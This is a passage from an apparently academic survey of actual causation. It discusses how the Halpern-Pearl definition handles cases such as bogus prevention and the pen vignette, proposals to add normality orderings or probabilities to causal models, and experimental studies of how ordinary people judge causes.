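2. We can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find a new value x′ for X and values w for W such that:
   - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ
   - (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z₀] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of the rest of Z, where z₀ stands for the actual values.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

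The first and third conditions are the same as in the but-for test. In the second, Z contains the path from the cause to the outcome, and W contains all the other variables. Part (a) is the but-for test, except that we may also change the variables in W. Part (b) limits these changes by requiring that the outcome still occur when X keeps its actual value, even if we make only some of the changes to W and hold parts of the path as they actually were. If W is empty, only the but-for test remains, so anything that passes that test is also a cause under this definition.

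In the disjunctive fire, F = max(L, M), and lightning and a match are both present. To test whether the lightning is a cause, we put L and F in Z and M in W, and set M to 0. Without the match, the forest burns if and only if lightning strikes, so L = 1 meets both parts of the second condition. The same reasoning with L and M exchanged shows that the match is a cause too.

The backup assassin example shows why part (b) is needed. Let A be 1 if the assassin poisons the drink, R be 1 if the backup is ready, B be 1 if the backup poisons the drink, and D be 1 if the victim dies. The equations are B = (1 − A) × R and D = max(A, B). If we hold B at its actual value of 0, the death depends on A, so the assassin's act is a cause. The death depends on the backup's readiness only if we set A to 0. But if we also hold B at its actual value, the victim survives even though the backup is ready. This violates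 part (b), so the backup's readiness is not a cause.

### Same equations, different answers

Suppose an assassin has a lethal poison but loses his nerve and doesn't put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralized the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Philosophers call this bogus prevention, because there was nothing to prevent. Halpern and Hitchcock expect most people to deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive.

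Let N be 1 if the assassin leaves out the poison, B if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and S if the victim survives. Then S = max(N, B), and all three variables are 1. This is the model of the disjunctive fire with different labels. Under any definition of causation that uses only the equations and the context, if the match caused the fire, the antidote must have caused the survival. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism.

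Their second example has the same structure as the backup assassin. Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and then the second adds poison. If the first had not added the antidote, the second would not have added the poison. Let A be 1 if the first adds the antidote, P if the second adds the poison, and S if the victim survives. The equations are P = A and S = max(A, 1 − P). Replacing 1 − P with B, and S with D, gives the equations for the assassin and a backup who is always ready.

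The Halpern-Pearl definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, because if we hold the poison fixed, he would have died without the antidote. Many people disagree, since adding the antidote also created the only threat to his life.

These pairs give a different reason for adding norms than the pen experiment does. In the pen experiment, people favor one of two events that the definition treats as equal, whereas in bogus prevention they reject something that the definition counts as a cause. The evidence from bogus prevention is weaker because it rests mainly on philosophers' reports of what people would say. In *Causal Models and Default*, Nappo (2016) criticizes the arguments for supplementing the equations with a normality ordering. Another way to handle bogus prevention is to add a variable for whether any poison was actually neutralized.

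### Ranking worlds

An extended causal model consists of a structural causal model and a ranking of worlds. A world here is any assignment of values to all the endogenous variables, even one that violates the equations. For example, one world for the dry forest has a lit match and no fire.

The notation s ⪰ t means that world s is at least as normal as world t, and s ≻ t means that s is strictly more normal. The ranking is a partial preorder, which means that every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ t and t ⪰ v, then s ⪰ v. Two worlds can be equally normal. They can also be incomparable, because someone may be unwilling to say either that one is more normal or that they are equally normal.

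People usually have opinions about how normal particular events are, rather than whole worlds. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore suggest a rough rule for ranking worlds. A world s is more normal than a world t if some variables have more typical values in s than in t and none have less typical values. If each world is more typical in some respects, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. It is also typical for variables to obey the model's equations.

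The ranking affects the definition of cause in two ways. First, part (a) of the second condition now requires the witness, the world that shows the outcome depended on the event, to be at least as normal as the actual world. This is meant to reflect Kahneman and Miller's observation that people imagine changing exceptional features more readily than routine ones. Second, the ranking grades each cause by its most normal witness, since an event may have several. The more normal that witness is compared with those of other candidates, the more willing people should be to call the event a cause.

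The equations alone determine which counterfactuals are true, including what would have happened without the match or the antidote. The ranking only determines whether those alternatives count when judging causation. This fits the evidence from the pen and traffic studies, where the outcome clearly depended on both people. It differs from Lucas and Kemp's account, in which what usually happens can change the answer to a counterfactual question.

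### The pens again

In the pen vignette, let P be 1 if the professor takes a pen, A if the assistant takes one, and T if the receptionist is in trouble. The equation is T = min(P, A), and three worlds matter.

| World | P | A | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Witness for the professor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Witness for the assistant | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the professor's witness, he follows the rule and the assistant does something permitted. In the assistant's witness, the professor still breaks the rule. The professor's witness is more normal, so his act gets the higher grade.

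Whether the assistant's act is a lesser cause or no cause at all depends on how normal it is for an assistant to leave the pens alone. If leaving them is as normal as taking them, his witness is as normal as the actual world and his act remains a cause. But in the story, assistants typically take pens. If leaving them is less typical, his witness is less normal than the actual world and his act doesn't count as a cause. Participants' average rating of 2.8 for the assistant, on the disagreeing side of neutral, could fit either result.

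The theory also explains why the professor's permission affects the assistant's rating. The assistant's witness includes the professor taking a pen, so allowing professors to take pens makes the witness more normal. Halpern and Hitchcock report that when Sytsma and colleagues gave both men permission, the assistant's average rating rose from 2.51 to 3.53 and the professor's fell from 4.05 to 3.0. This account assumes that people can tell who broke a norm before they decide who caused the problem, so it would not work for a rule like "don't cause problems".

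The same treatment makes a lit match, but not oxygen, a cause of a fire. A world with a match and no oxygen is less normal than the actual one, so it can't serve as a witness. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, the ranking changes and oxygen can be a cause. The revised definition thus denies that oxygen is an actual cause of an ordinary fire, which is a stronger claim than that people don't bother to mention it. Mill and Lewis would call that a mistake. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the match and the oxygen should be treated equally in the equations, where the fire depends on both.

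The reply leaves some difficulties. A referee worried that a typical event could never be a cause if its absence would be atypical. Suppose a dam holds during exceptionally heavy rain and a town escapes flooding. Dams normally hold, but this one still seems to have saved the town. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that what is typical for the dam may depend on the rain, so that a break would not be atypical in such a storm. This gives the right answer, but only because the modeler has carefully considered what normality is relative to. Lipton's example of old people dying of pneumonia needs similar care. The disease can count as a cause if we treat it as a failure of healthy functioning, but perhaps not if we consider only how common it is at that age.

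### Back to the bodyguards

In bogus prevention, the only witness for the antidote is the world where the assassin adds poison, the bodyguard adds no antidote and the victim dies. The assassin's behavior is less typical in that world than in the actual one, but the bodyguard's is more typical, since people don't usually put antidotes in coffee. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, and the antidote isn't a cause.

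The assassin's decision to leave out the poison has the same witness, so it isn't a cause either. Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this especially counterintuitive. But someone might well say that the victim survived because the assassin changed his mind, and no ranking of these worlds can make his decision a cause without also making the antidote one.

The case of the two bodyguards is harder. If adding an antidote and adding poison are both atypical, the witness seems more normal than the actual world, because the witness has only the poison and the actual world has both. The antidote would then be a cause after all.

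Halpern and Hitchcock respond by ranking the ways the second bodyguard's behavior could depend on the first's. Never adding poison is most typical, adding it only after the antidote is less typical, and adding it regardless is least typical. The actual plot is deceitful, but in the witness the second bodyguard is prepared to commit murder. The two worlds are therefore incomparable in normality, so the antidote is not a cause. In the witness for the backup assassin case, the backup doesn't poison the drink even though the assassin hasn't. That is more normal than standing ready to kill, so the assassin's act remains a cause.

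This distinction is reasonable, but it departs from the default assumption that variables typically obey their equations. Halpern and Hitchcock can restore the assumption by adding a variable for the second bodyguard's intentions, which may be harmless, deceitful or murderous. They conjecture that adding variables can always formally restore it, but admit that the new variables may not correspond to anything real. Their solution to this example depends on details that are not in the equations or in a simple list of typical acts.

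### Four views about an unwatered garden

While a homeowner is away in hot weather, her neighbor doesn't water her flowers, and they die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbor waters the flowers, and D be 1 if they die, with each variable 0 otherwise. The equation is D = H × (1 − W), so the flowers would have survived if the weather had been cool or the neighbor had watered them. Philosophers agree that the flowers would have survived in both cases, but disagree about whether the neighbor's omission was a cause of their death.

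Halpern and Hitchcock represent four positions by ranking the same three worlds. In the table, "cool" is the world with cool weather and no watering, which is the witness for the heat. "Watered" is the world with hot weather and watering, which is the witness for the omission. The flowers survive in both.

| Position | Ranking | Did the omission cause the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Helen Beebee, Michael Moore) | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | No |
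| Omissions have a secondary causal status (Phil Dowe, Ned Hall) | cool ≻ watered ⪰ actual | Yes, but less than the heat did |
| Omissions are genuine causes (David Lewis, Jonathan Schaffer) | cool and watered equal or nearly so, both ⪰ actual | Yes, about as much as the heat did |
| It depends on what the neighbor was supposed to do (Sarah McGrath) | watered ⪰ actual only if she was supposed to water them | Only if she was supposed to water them |

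The first ranking treats not acting as more normal than acting, but it isn't always clear whether someone is acting. An action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath may be doing something or merely not breathing. The third ranking also makes every other neighbor's failure to water the flowers a cause, while the fourth can exclude neighbors with no obligation.

The dispute could be about normality, but it may instead be about what causation is. Beebee thinks omissions explain outcomes without causing them, and she could accept that watering the flowers would have been perfectly normal. The fourth ranking has the best support as a description of ordinary judgments. In experiments by Henne and colleagues, far more people said that Kate's failure to oil a machine caused its breakdown when she was Janet's backup.

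Even the fourth view doesn't settle which norm matters. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood raised the case of a homeowner who asks a neighbor known to be unreliable to water the flowers. The neighbor is supposed to water them, but nobody should expect her to. Halpern and Hitchcock guess that people would call her less of a cause because the homeowner chose her badly. They leave the question to experiments, since their framework doesn't specify how to combine the two norms.

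### Long chains and malicious strangers

The grading can also separate near causes from remote ones. In Halpern and Hitchcock's description of *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case of 1877, a match lit aboard a ship ignited a cask of rum, and the fire destroyed the ship. The insurer, Lloyd's, lost a large sum, and a ruined executive killed himself. The court ruled that lighting the match was not a legal cause of his death.

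Suppose four conditions are atypical: there is rum near the match, there is other flammable material near the rum, Lloyd's has insured the ship, and the executive is mentally unstable. The suicide depended on the match only because all four conditions held, so all four must hold in the match's witness. The suicide depended on the insurer's loss as long as the executive was unstable, so everything else can take its normal value in the loss's witness. The loss therefore gets a higher grade than the match, although the match is still a cause.

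On this account, a cause's grade falls as it requires more abnormal conditions, regardless of how many links the causal chain has. If the rum, the other flammable material and the insurance were all perfectly normal, the match and the loss would have the same best witness and therefore the same grade. That may be a weakness, because people might consider the match a more remote cause than the loss even then.

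The second example resembles Hart and Honoré's man with the petrol. Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. In law, Anne's act is a cause of the fire if Bob is merely careless, but not if he is malicious. Halpern and Hitchcock rank Bob's carelessness as less abnormal than Anne's negligence, and malice as more abnormal than either. In the witness for Anne's act, she is careful but Bob is still at fault, while in the witness for Bob's act, Anne is still negligent. Anne's witness is therefore more normal than Bob's when he is careless, and less normal when he is malicious. This matches the direction of the legal judgment, but when Bob is malicious, Anne's act is still a lesser cause under the theory, whereas in law it is not a cause at all.

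### Numbers, partial orders and contexts

An earlier version of the theory assigns each world a rank, either a natural number or infinity, with less normal worlds ranked higher. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, requires the witness to have a rank no higher than that of the actual world. He considered requiring a strictly lower rank but rejected the idea because of what it implies about elections. If a candidate wins by six votes to five and all voting patterns are equally normal, no witness could be more normal than the actual world, so none of her six supporters would count as a cause of her victory.

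The ranks work well for omissions. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors and assigns one of them to Billy, but nobody treats him and he stays sick. Halpern gives rank 1 to worlds where the assigned doctor treats Billy, rank 2 to those where nobody treats him, and rank 3 to those where a different doctor does. The actual world has rank 2, so the assigned doctor's failure to treat Billy is a cause of his staying sick, and the other 99 doctors' failures aren't.

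Bogus prevention is harder to handle. In Halpern's example, a world has rank 0 if the coffee contains neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 if it contains one of them, and rank 2 if it contains both. The actual coffee contains only antidote and the coffee in the witness contains only poison, so both worlds have rank 1. Halpern's condition requires only that the witness be at least as normal as the actual world, so the antidote counts as a cause. Halpern concludes that it doesn't, because he takes the witness to be less normal.

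Huber (2014), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, found the same tie in a 2010 paper by Halpern and Hitchcock. He repairs it by comparing the witness with the most normal world in which the side variables have their actual values. Here the side variable is the assassin's restraint, and the most normal world without poison has no antidote either. That world has rank 0, so the witness is too abnormal to count. Halpern and Hitchcock's later theory avoids the tie by allowing the two worlds to be incomparable.

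Huber also wants to replace the equations and the normality ranking with a single family of rankings. On his account, "if A were the case, C would be" is true if C holds in all the lowest-ranked worlds where A holds. Ranking worlds by normality alone gives the wrong result for the disjunctive fire. The most normal world without a match has no lightning either, so the ranking implies that the forest would not have burned without the match. Huber therefore adjusts the normality ranking to what actually happened, including the lightning, and uses the adjusted ranking to evaluate the counterfactual.

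*Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* argues for keeping the equations and the normality ordering separate. Suppose the department chair forbids professors to take pens, and Professor Smith deliberately ignores her. The equations should imply that he would take a pen under the ban, and the normality ordering should count this as a violation. A single ordering can't do both if it must treat whatever obeys the equations as more normal. Huber could perhaps make Smith's act exogenous, so that no equation governs it, and let the adjustment to the facts hold it fixed. But even then he needs one ranking for the norm and another for the counterfactual, so the unification is less complete than it appears.

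A practical objection applies to every version. A doctor who considers just five yes-or-no variables has 32 possible worlds, and there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to put them in strict order. Nobody could learn such an order one world at a time. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* proposes two default rules that make this unnecessary:

- Variables typically obey their equations.
- Typical values of different variables are incomparable unless someone has a reason to compare them.

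With these rules, we can generate an ordering for the disjunctive fire from its equation and two judgments, that lightning is atypical and that dropping a match is atypical. Fires started only by lightning and fires started only by arson are then incomparable. If we add that arson is less typical than lightning, perhaps because it is a crime, the fire started by lightning becomes more normal than the one started by arson. Needing so few judgments makes it more plausible that people could use such orderings, but it doesn't show that they do.

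In his 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Halpern offers an alternative that orders contexts instead of worlds. Each context produces exactly one world, which always obeys the equations, so we no longer have to decide how normal it would be for a dry forest not to burn when someone drops a match. This makes little difference in the pen example, since each witness is also the world produced by a context in which only one man takes a pen. It matters more in the bodyguard example, because no context in the simple model produces poison without the antidote. The modeler would need to add something like the variable for the second bodyguard's intentions.

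### When either cause is enough

The theory explains abnormal inflation and supersession in conjunctive structures, but it can't explain abnormal deflation. When lightning and a match are each enough to start a fire, the only witness for either is the world with no lightning, no match and no fire. The theory must therefore give both the same grade, whichever is unusual or forbidden, but people lower only the abnormal event's rating.

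No ordering can fix this, because the problem comes from the shared witness. Using the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, which lets us hold other variables only at their actual values, doesn't help either. Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Joseph Y. Halpern, Actual Causality*, note that Halpern presents this version as his best. But it makes the lightning and the match together the cause of the disjunctive fire, so neither has its own grade.

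The game with the 5%, 50% and 95% urns, where the player needs two colored balls to win, further tests the ordering. Suppose he draws a colored ball from every urn. In the most normal world where he loses, he draws a colored ball only from the 95% urn. That world is the best witness for both of the other draws, so the ordering ranks those two equally as causes, above the 95% draw. But people clearly preferred the 50% urn to the 5% urn.

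If he instead draws a black ball from the 95% urn, he needs both of the other colored balls. The witness for the 5% draw is then a world where he misses at the 5% urn, and that miss is more normal than one at the 50% urn. The ordering correctly favors the 5% draw this time. The ordering captures part of the pattern but, unlike the correlation measure, can't represent how often an event would have made a difference.

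An ordering also shows only which of two witnesses is more normal, not by how much. It therefore can't predict a result like the one in the study by Gill and colleagues, where breaking a rule raised Sam's rating more when Brook also broke one. Halpern and Hitchcock claim only that people's willingness to call something a cause increases with the normality of its witness. To predict the size of the effect, they would need to add something like the numbers in the probabilistic measures.

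### Does this make causation subjective?

Many philosophers think causation is an objective feature of the world. If causes depend on norms, causation would be subjective, since people with different morals can disagree about what caused an outcome even when they agree on all the facts. Halpern and Hitchcock also list the worries that causation would be socially constructed, because societies create many norms; value-laden, because moral norms carry values; context-dependent, because the context may have to settle which of several norms applies; and vague, because normality comes in degrees. Huber reports that causal models including normality meet with "incredulous stares", which is one of his reasons for interpreting his rankings objectively.

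Halpern and Hitchcock accept that all of this is true of actual causation but deny that it is true of causal structure. The equations don't depend on anyone's norms. Actual causation is a more specialized idea that people use to assign responsibility after the event. They argue that we overlook the difference because English uses the plain verb "cause" for actual causation, whether we are talking about an assassin or a neuron.

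This answers the worry that norms would distort science. An engineer and a judge can use the same equations for a short circuit even if they disagree about which wire caused it. It helps less when a court wants to know what a defendant caused before deciding whether he was at fault. Such a court would do better to ask first what depended on his act, which it can answer from the equations alone, and then consider norms.

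Halpern and Hitchcock also deny that the choice of ordering is arbitrary. A lawyer who argues that an arsonist caused a forest fire has to defend her view of what was normal. She may point out that the law forbids fires at that time of year, or that nobody could have foreseen the lightning. The jury can assess each argument separately, without ranking whole worlds.

But the definition doesn't require this. If someone ranks the actual world strictly above every alternative, no witness is normal enough, and nothing counts as a cause of the fire. A defense lawyer could propose that ordering without contradicting herself, and the jury would have to reject it as a bad account of what is normal.

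## Can probabilities or a better choice of variables replace the ordering?

In *Cause without Default*, Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) complain that additions like a normality ordering "come close to a free parameter" in an otherwise precise formalism. If a model's probabilities or variables could produce the same results, the ordering would be unnecessary.

### Using frequencies

Modelers often give each context a probability because they need to predict how often things will happen. These probabilities might already capture statistical norms, since an unusual event is one with a low probability.

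Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, develop this idea in a language for writing causal laws whose effects have probabilities. Under their definition, the strength of C as a cause of E is

strength = P(E doesn't happen if we prevent C) × P(C doesn't happen).

The first factor is calculated while holding fixed, roughly, the other events that C needed to bring about E.

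Probabilities have an advantage over an ordering. Suppose a player wins a car if a ten-sided die lands on 1. If it doesn't, she gets 100 more throws and wins if none of them lands on 1. Her first throw lands on 1. This throw clearly caused her to win, but Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering seems to imply that it didn't. In any world where she loses, at least one later throw is an unlikely 1, so no such world is at least as normal as the actual one. Each of these worlds is improbable, but she would almost certainly lose if the first throw failed, because the chance of 100 throws without a 1 is about 0.00003. The first factor is therefore close to 1, and the throw's strength is about 0.9.

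Frequencies don't help with the pen vignette, because professors and assistants both typically take pens. Beckers and Vennekens represent this with probabilities of 0.7 for the professor and 0.8 for the assistant. The shortage depended on both men, so the first factor is 1 for each, which gives the professor a strength of 0.3 and the assistant 0.2. Even this small difference comes from an arbitrary choice of numbers, and swapping the two probabilities would make the assistant the stronger cause although the rule would be the same. More data about who takes pens wouldn't help, because the rule concerns what professors ought to do.

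Beckers and Vennekens therefore give the professor's act a second, "normative" probability for how he should behave. If this is 0.1, his strength rises to 0.9 while the assistant's stays at 0.2. The original probability is still needed to predict how often the pens run out. If the two men decide independently, this happens on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of mornings, whereas using the normative probability would give 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. Beckers and Vennekens accordingly stipulate that normative probabilities don't affect how the system behaves.

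The sampling propensities that Icard and colleagues use represent how readily people imagine an event, and nobody can work them out from how often professors take pens either. Both proposals replace the ranking with numbers but still add information about what is normal. Beckers and Vennekens's version has the advantage of keeping what usually happens separate from what ought to happen.

Using probabilities doesn't guarantee the right predictions, though. Beckers and Vennekens's formula gives the assistant a causal strength of 0.2 whether or not the professor is allowed to take a pen, so it doesn't predict supersession. When either of two independent events would have been enough for the outcome, the formula gives both the same strength, (1 − P(C)) × (1 − P(A)), although people favor the more normal one. The necessity-sufficiency and correlation measures do better here because they combine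 the probabilities differently.

### Adding a variable

Another approach is to look for a mistake in the model. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* shows that leaving out variables can change which events count as causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, it has the same structure as the disjunctive fire model, and the Halpern-Pearl definition counts both throws as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock add a variable for each rock that represents whether it hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock hits it only if Suzy's doesn't, and when the model includes this dependence, only Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

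The same repair works for bogus prevention. In the simple model, the victim survives if the assassin leaves out the poison or the bodyguard adds the antidote, so S = max(N, B). Let K be 1 if the antidote neutralizes some poison. The equations become

K = min(B, 1 − N) and S = max(N, K).

There was no poison to neutralize, so K is actually 0. To show that the survival depended on the antidote, we have to suppose that the assassin added the poison. But part (b) of the definition requires the victim to survive with the antidote even when we hold K at its actual value of 0. With poison in the cup and nothing neutralized, he dies, so the antidote is not a cause.

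The assassin's restraint is a cause, because the victim dies if we hold K at 0 and change only N. This result is better than the normality ordering's, since no ranking could treat the restraint and the antidote differently.

Adding variables can also create problems. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on time. If the switch is the only variable, throwing it isn't a cause of the arrival, since the train would have arrived anyway. If the model also has variables for whether each track is blocked, throwing the switch can then count as a cause under the definition. Both tracks are in fact clear, but the arrival would have depended on the switch if the right one had been blocked. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a normality ordering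 can prevent this result, presumably by treating a blocked track as abnormal.

No additional variable can solve the pen case. The receptionist would have had a pen if the assistant had not taken one, and any accurate model that includes his act must preserve this fact. His act therefore passes the but-for test whatever other details we add. The new variable helped in the antidote case because the survival did not depend on the antidote in the actual circumstances, whereas the pen shortage did depend on the assistant's act.

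### Leaving a variable out

A model could still exclude the assistant's act by having no variable for it. Blanchard and Schaffer recommend suspecting the model whenever it produces a strange result. Fischer explains in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* that they rely on a rule modelers have other reasons to accept, that a model should include only possibilities we are willing to take seriously. Suppose some flowers die because nobody waters them. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, but also if the Queen of England had. Blanchard and Schaffer think we ignore the queen because we can't seriously imagine her watering them, so a good model has no variable for her and needs no ordering to exclude her.

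This is a natural way to handle the queen but not the assistant, because we can easily imagine an assistant leaving a pen on the desk. A model without that possibility would also be a poor guide for the receptionist, because it would omit the option of asking the assistants to leave her one.

Blanchard and Schaffer would attribute the pen case to bias, but bias does not easily explain why people single out misplaced wires and faulty levers as causes. Blanchard has since written in *Invariance and Causation by Absence* that it is an empirical question how much normality contributes to people's causal judgments about absences.

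Fischer accepts that better models can deal with cases like bogus prevention, but he objects that judgments of normality may be hidden in the choice of variables. Someone might believe that watering the flowers is the queen's job and that the gardener isn't supposed to do it. If he models only what he takes seriously, his model will include the queen but not the gardener. His strange view about duties then distorts his account of what the flowers' survival depended on, as well as his opinion about who caused their death. Fischer argues that when views about what is normal are unclear or eccentric, it is better to keep them in a separate part of the model.

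He illustrates this with a dispute about why deaths in the central Mediterranean rose between 2015 and 2016. Frontex, the European border agency, reported that rescue missions near the Libyan coast had unintentionally encouraged smugglers to organize more dangerous crossings. Forensic Oceanography, a research group in London, challenged this and pointed to other factors, such as a lack of seaworthy boats and the involvement of Libyan militias. It also treated rescue at sea as normal, whereas Frontex suggested that the missions were something new.

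If each side leaves out whatever it doesn't take seriously, nobody can tell why a variable is missing. The modeler may think that the factor makes no difference to the deaths, or that it does but nobody should consider changing it. The first is a factual claim that evidence could refute, while the second is a claim about norms. Fischer proposes that both sides use a model with all the disputed variables and express their views about norms as defaults. He presents this as advice for people who disagree, and doubts that they usually start with the same model.

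### Writing the rule into the model

One could also try to represent the rule itself as a variable. Let R be 1 if the department forbids professors to take pens and 0 if it doesn't. The professors in the vignette ignore the rule, so the shortage would still occur if R were 0, but R changes whom people call the cause.

We might add another variable, V, which is 1 if a professor breaks the rule. Its equation is V = min(R, P), where P is 1 if Professor Smith takes a pen. The two men then no longer have the same role in the model, because the professor's act affects V and the assistant's does not. A definition could then favor any cause of the shortage that also makes V equal to 1.

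But this works only if the definition treats V as special. Suppose the department has no rule about pens, and instead R is 1 if an alarm on the professors' side of the desk is switched on, and V is 1 if the alarm rings. The equations are the same, but there is no obvious reason to call the professor the cause of the shortage just because he also set off an alarm. To get different answers in the two departments, we have to mark V = 1 as a violation in one and not in the other, and that mark is a simple normality ordering.

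A variable for the rule is still useful for other purposes. In a department where professors usually obey, we could use it to predict what would happen if the rule changed. Variables for what each person knows about the rule could help explain why people judge an ignorant rule-breaker differently. But a person can know that a rule exists, and what follows from it, without treating its violation as abnormal. For example, someone who thinks the rule is unjust can accept every equation in the model and still refuse to mark V as abnormal.

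### Is the psychology relevant to causation?

Some philosophers would leave norms out for a different reason. The pen experiments show how people judge causes, and those judgments may be a poor guide to what causation is.

Nappo criticizes the ordering on theoretical rather than experimental grounds. He argues that it makes the account less clear, predicts conflicting intuitions in cases where people's judgments are firm, and is open to counterexamples. He thinks the equations can't provide a complete theory of what it is for one event to cause another, with or without an ordering, although they may be useful for representing causal structure.

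In *Norms in Actual Causation*, McDonald grants for the sake of argument that the ordinary concept of a cause involves norms, but denies that causation itself must therefore involve them. A theory of causation should fit both people's judgments about cases and their belief that causation doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. McDonald tries to do both by treating causation as relative to a set of possibilities. The professor's act caused the shortage relative to the possibility that he leaves the pens alone, and the assistant's act caused it relative to the possibility that only the assistant leaves them alone. Both relations are equally real, and norms merely lead people to pay attention to the first.

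Philosophers who build norms into their definitions, including Ned Hall, Dmitri Gallow and Halpern, can reply that the equations can be identical in cases where the causes seem to differ. Adding a variable for neutralized poison weakens this argument, but the pen case still supports it. They can also use Hitchcock's argument that the concept of a cause is worth having because it helps people find suitable things to change. McDonald answers that people may have a concept because of how they learn. People notice causes partly through cues they can observe on a single occasion, such as one thing touching another just before the second one moves, and this doesn't require norms.

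Some of these philosophers also want definitions that depend less on the modeler's choices. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* makes the division of values into default and deviant one of the five components of a causal model, as part of a theory meant to give the same verdicts across models. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther describe Gallow's 2021 theory as perhaps the current culmination of the counterfactual approach, so defaults are not a marginal idea in this field.

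Kaiserman proposes a simpler revision, under which an event caused an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred if the default event had. The default is the highest-ranked event in a set of incompatible alternatives that includes the event itself. If an assistant's default is to take a pen, his taking one isn't a cause, because the default is what actually happened. The professor's default is to leave the pens alone, so his taking one is a cause. The antidote isn't a cause, since the victim would have survived without it. But by itself the revision doesn't help with the backup assassin, because the victim would have died even if the first assassin had done nothing.

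If the aim is to represent how people think, it matters less whether causation itself depends on norms. McDonald's account of the pen case still requires a record of which possibilities a person treats as normal, but the record becomes part of the theory of the person instead of the theory of causation.

### Testing the theories on ordinary people

Many theorists want their definitions to agree with what ordinary people say. In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose tested three such theories: the Halpern-Pearl definition, which uses only the equations; Hitchcock's 2007 theory, which divides each variable's values into defaults and deviations from them; and Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, which uses the normality ordering.

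In the main story, a company's computer crashes if two people log in at once. Lauren is allowed to log in and Jane isn't. Both do, and the computer crashes. According to Livengood and colleagues, all three theories imply that both women caused the crash. In Hitchcock's theory, not logging in is the default for both women. In Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, Lauren's act counts as a cause as long as staying logged out would have been no less normal for her, which holds because the policy permits her to log in but doesn't require it. Adding a variable for the state of the computer doesn't change these verdicts.

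The table shows average agreement, from 1 to 7, that each of them caused the crash.

| Version of the story | Lauren | Jane | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane isn't allowed to log in (72 people) | 2.42 | 5.21 | not asked |
| No rule (71 people) | 2.70 | 2.70 | not asked |
| No rule (62 people) | 2.74 | 2.56 | 6.44 |
| No rule, and the computer is designed for one user (66 people) | 3.18 | 3.23 | not asked |

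The first row shows the familiar result. A defender of the ordering can explain it by treating it as normal for Lauren to log in, so that the world in which she doesn't is too abnormal to be a witness. But this predicts that people will call both women causes when there is no rule, and participants instead tended to deny that either was. Forbidding Jane to log in raised her rating by about 2.5 points compared with the version without a rule, and hardly lowered Lauren's. The ordering accounts for the difference between the two women by excluding Lauren, but it doesn't explain why Jane's rating goes up.

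People may have been blaming the unstable computer, as the third row suggests, but they still tended to reject both women as causes when the computer was designed for only one user and so wasn't malfunctioning. Or they may have assumed that logging in was a normal part of each woman's day. To test this, Livengood and colleagues gave 269 people a simpler story in which Lauren is alone and the computer crashes if anyone logs in. Depending on the version, logging in was usual or unusual for her, or for people in her position, or the story left this out. Average ratings were all between 2.36 and 2.96. When the story then added that she wasn't allowed to log in, they rose to between 5.56 and 6.02.

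These results are hard to reconcile with the purely structural theory, since the crash clearly depended on Lauren, and with a theory in which what usually happens matters as much as what is allowed. Livengood and colleagues recommend removing statistical norms from the two norm-based theories and treating anything people are allowed to do as normal. With this change, both theories fit all the versions of the story.

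With this repair, the ordering has to rank one permitted option above another to exclude Lauren as a cause, because she is also allowed not to log in. Permission alone gives no reason for that ranking. The repair also can't cover the games with urns, where nobody breaks a rule and the chance of drawing a ball affects causal ratings. Livengood and colleagues are mainly concerned with judgments about people. They also suspect that the wording of some experiments matters. When 60 people rated whether the computer crashed "because Lauren logged in", the average was 4.03, compared with 2.70 for whether she "caused" the crash. That difference may explain the results of the coin and dice experiment, which used "because", but not the results of the games in which people were asked about causing.

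### Same predictions, different causes

An ordering is also hard to discover if it can't be derived from the equations and frequencies. Imagine two colleagues, Dana and Eli, who know how often professors and assistants take pens and agree that the pens run out only when both take them. Dana believes that only assistants are allowed to take pens, and Eli believes that only professors are. The table uses Beckers and Vennekens's probabilities and Halpern and Hitchcock's theory.

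| Question | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the pens run out? | 56% of mornings | 56% of mornings |
| How often would they run out if the assistants always took one? | 70% of mornings | 70% of mornings |
| Would there have been a pen on Monday if the assistant had not taken one? | Yes | Yes |
| Who caused Monday's shortage? | The professor | The assistant |

Dana and Eli would give the same answer to every question about what will happen, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened on Monday, because the equations and the probabilities of the contexts determine those answers. The ordering matters only when someone asks for the cause.

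Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, discuss a similar result for a different kind of ordering, which ranks worlds by closeness to the actual one. If two such orderings fit the same causal model in the required way, they can differ and still agree on every claim about what would happen if particular variables were set to particular values. They can disagree about less specific claims. Suppose Bob runs away from a ticking bomb that he could have defused with a 100-digit code. Whether the bomb would have exploded if he had stayed and tried a code depends on which code he enters in the closest world where he does so. In Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, even the answer to a question like this wouldn't reveal a normality ordering.

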